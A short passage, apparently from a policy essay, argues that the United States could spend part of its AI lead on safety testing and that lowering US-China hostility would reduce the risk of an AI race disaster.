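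The usual objection to slowing down is that if the United States does so and China does not, the United States may lose its lead without making anyone safer. As Sacks puts it, "the rest of the world won't play by our rules". In a Chinese state media article, Zhang (2026), *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, experts give this view some support when they say that American restrictions would not halt China's technological progress.

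A country can be more careful without giving up its lead. If American developers are seven months ahead, three more months of safety testing would use up less than half of that lead, even if Chinese developers did not slow down. Less hostility would also reduce the risk of disaster, without either side falling behind. In the two-team example with µ = 2 and public capabilities, halving enmity lowers that risk from 42 to 23 percent. Governments would still have to persuade each other that the change was genuine, and accusing each other's companies of theft makes that difficult.
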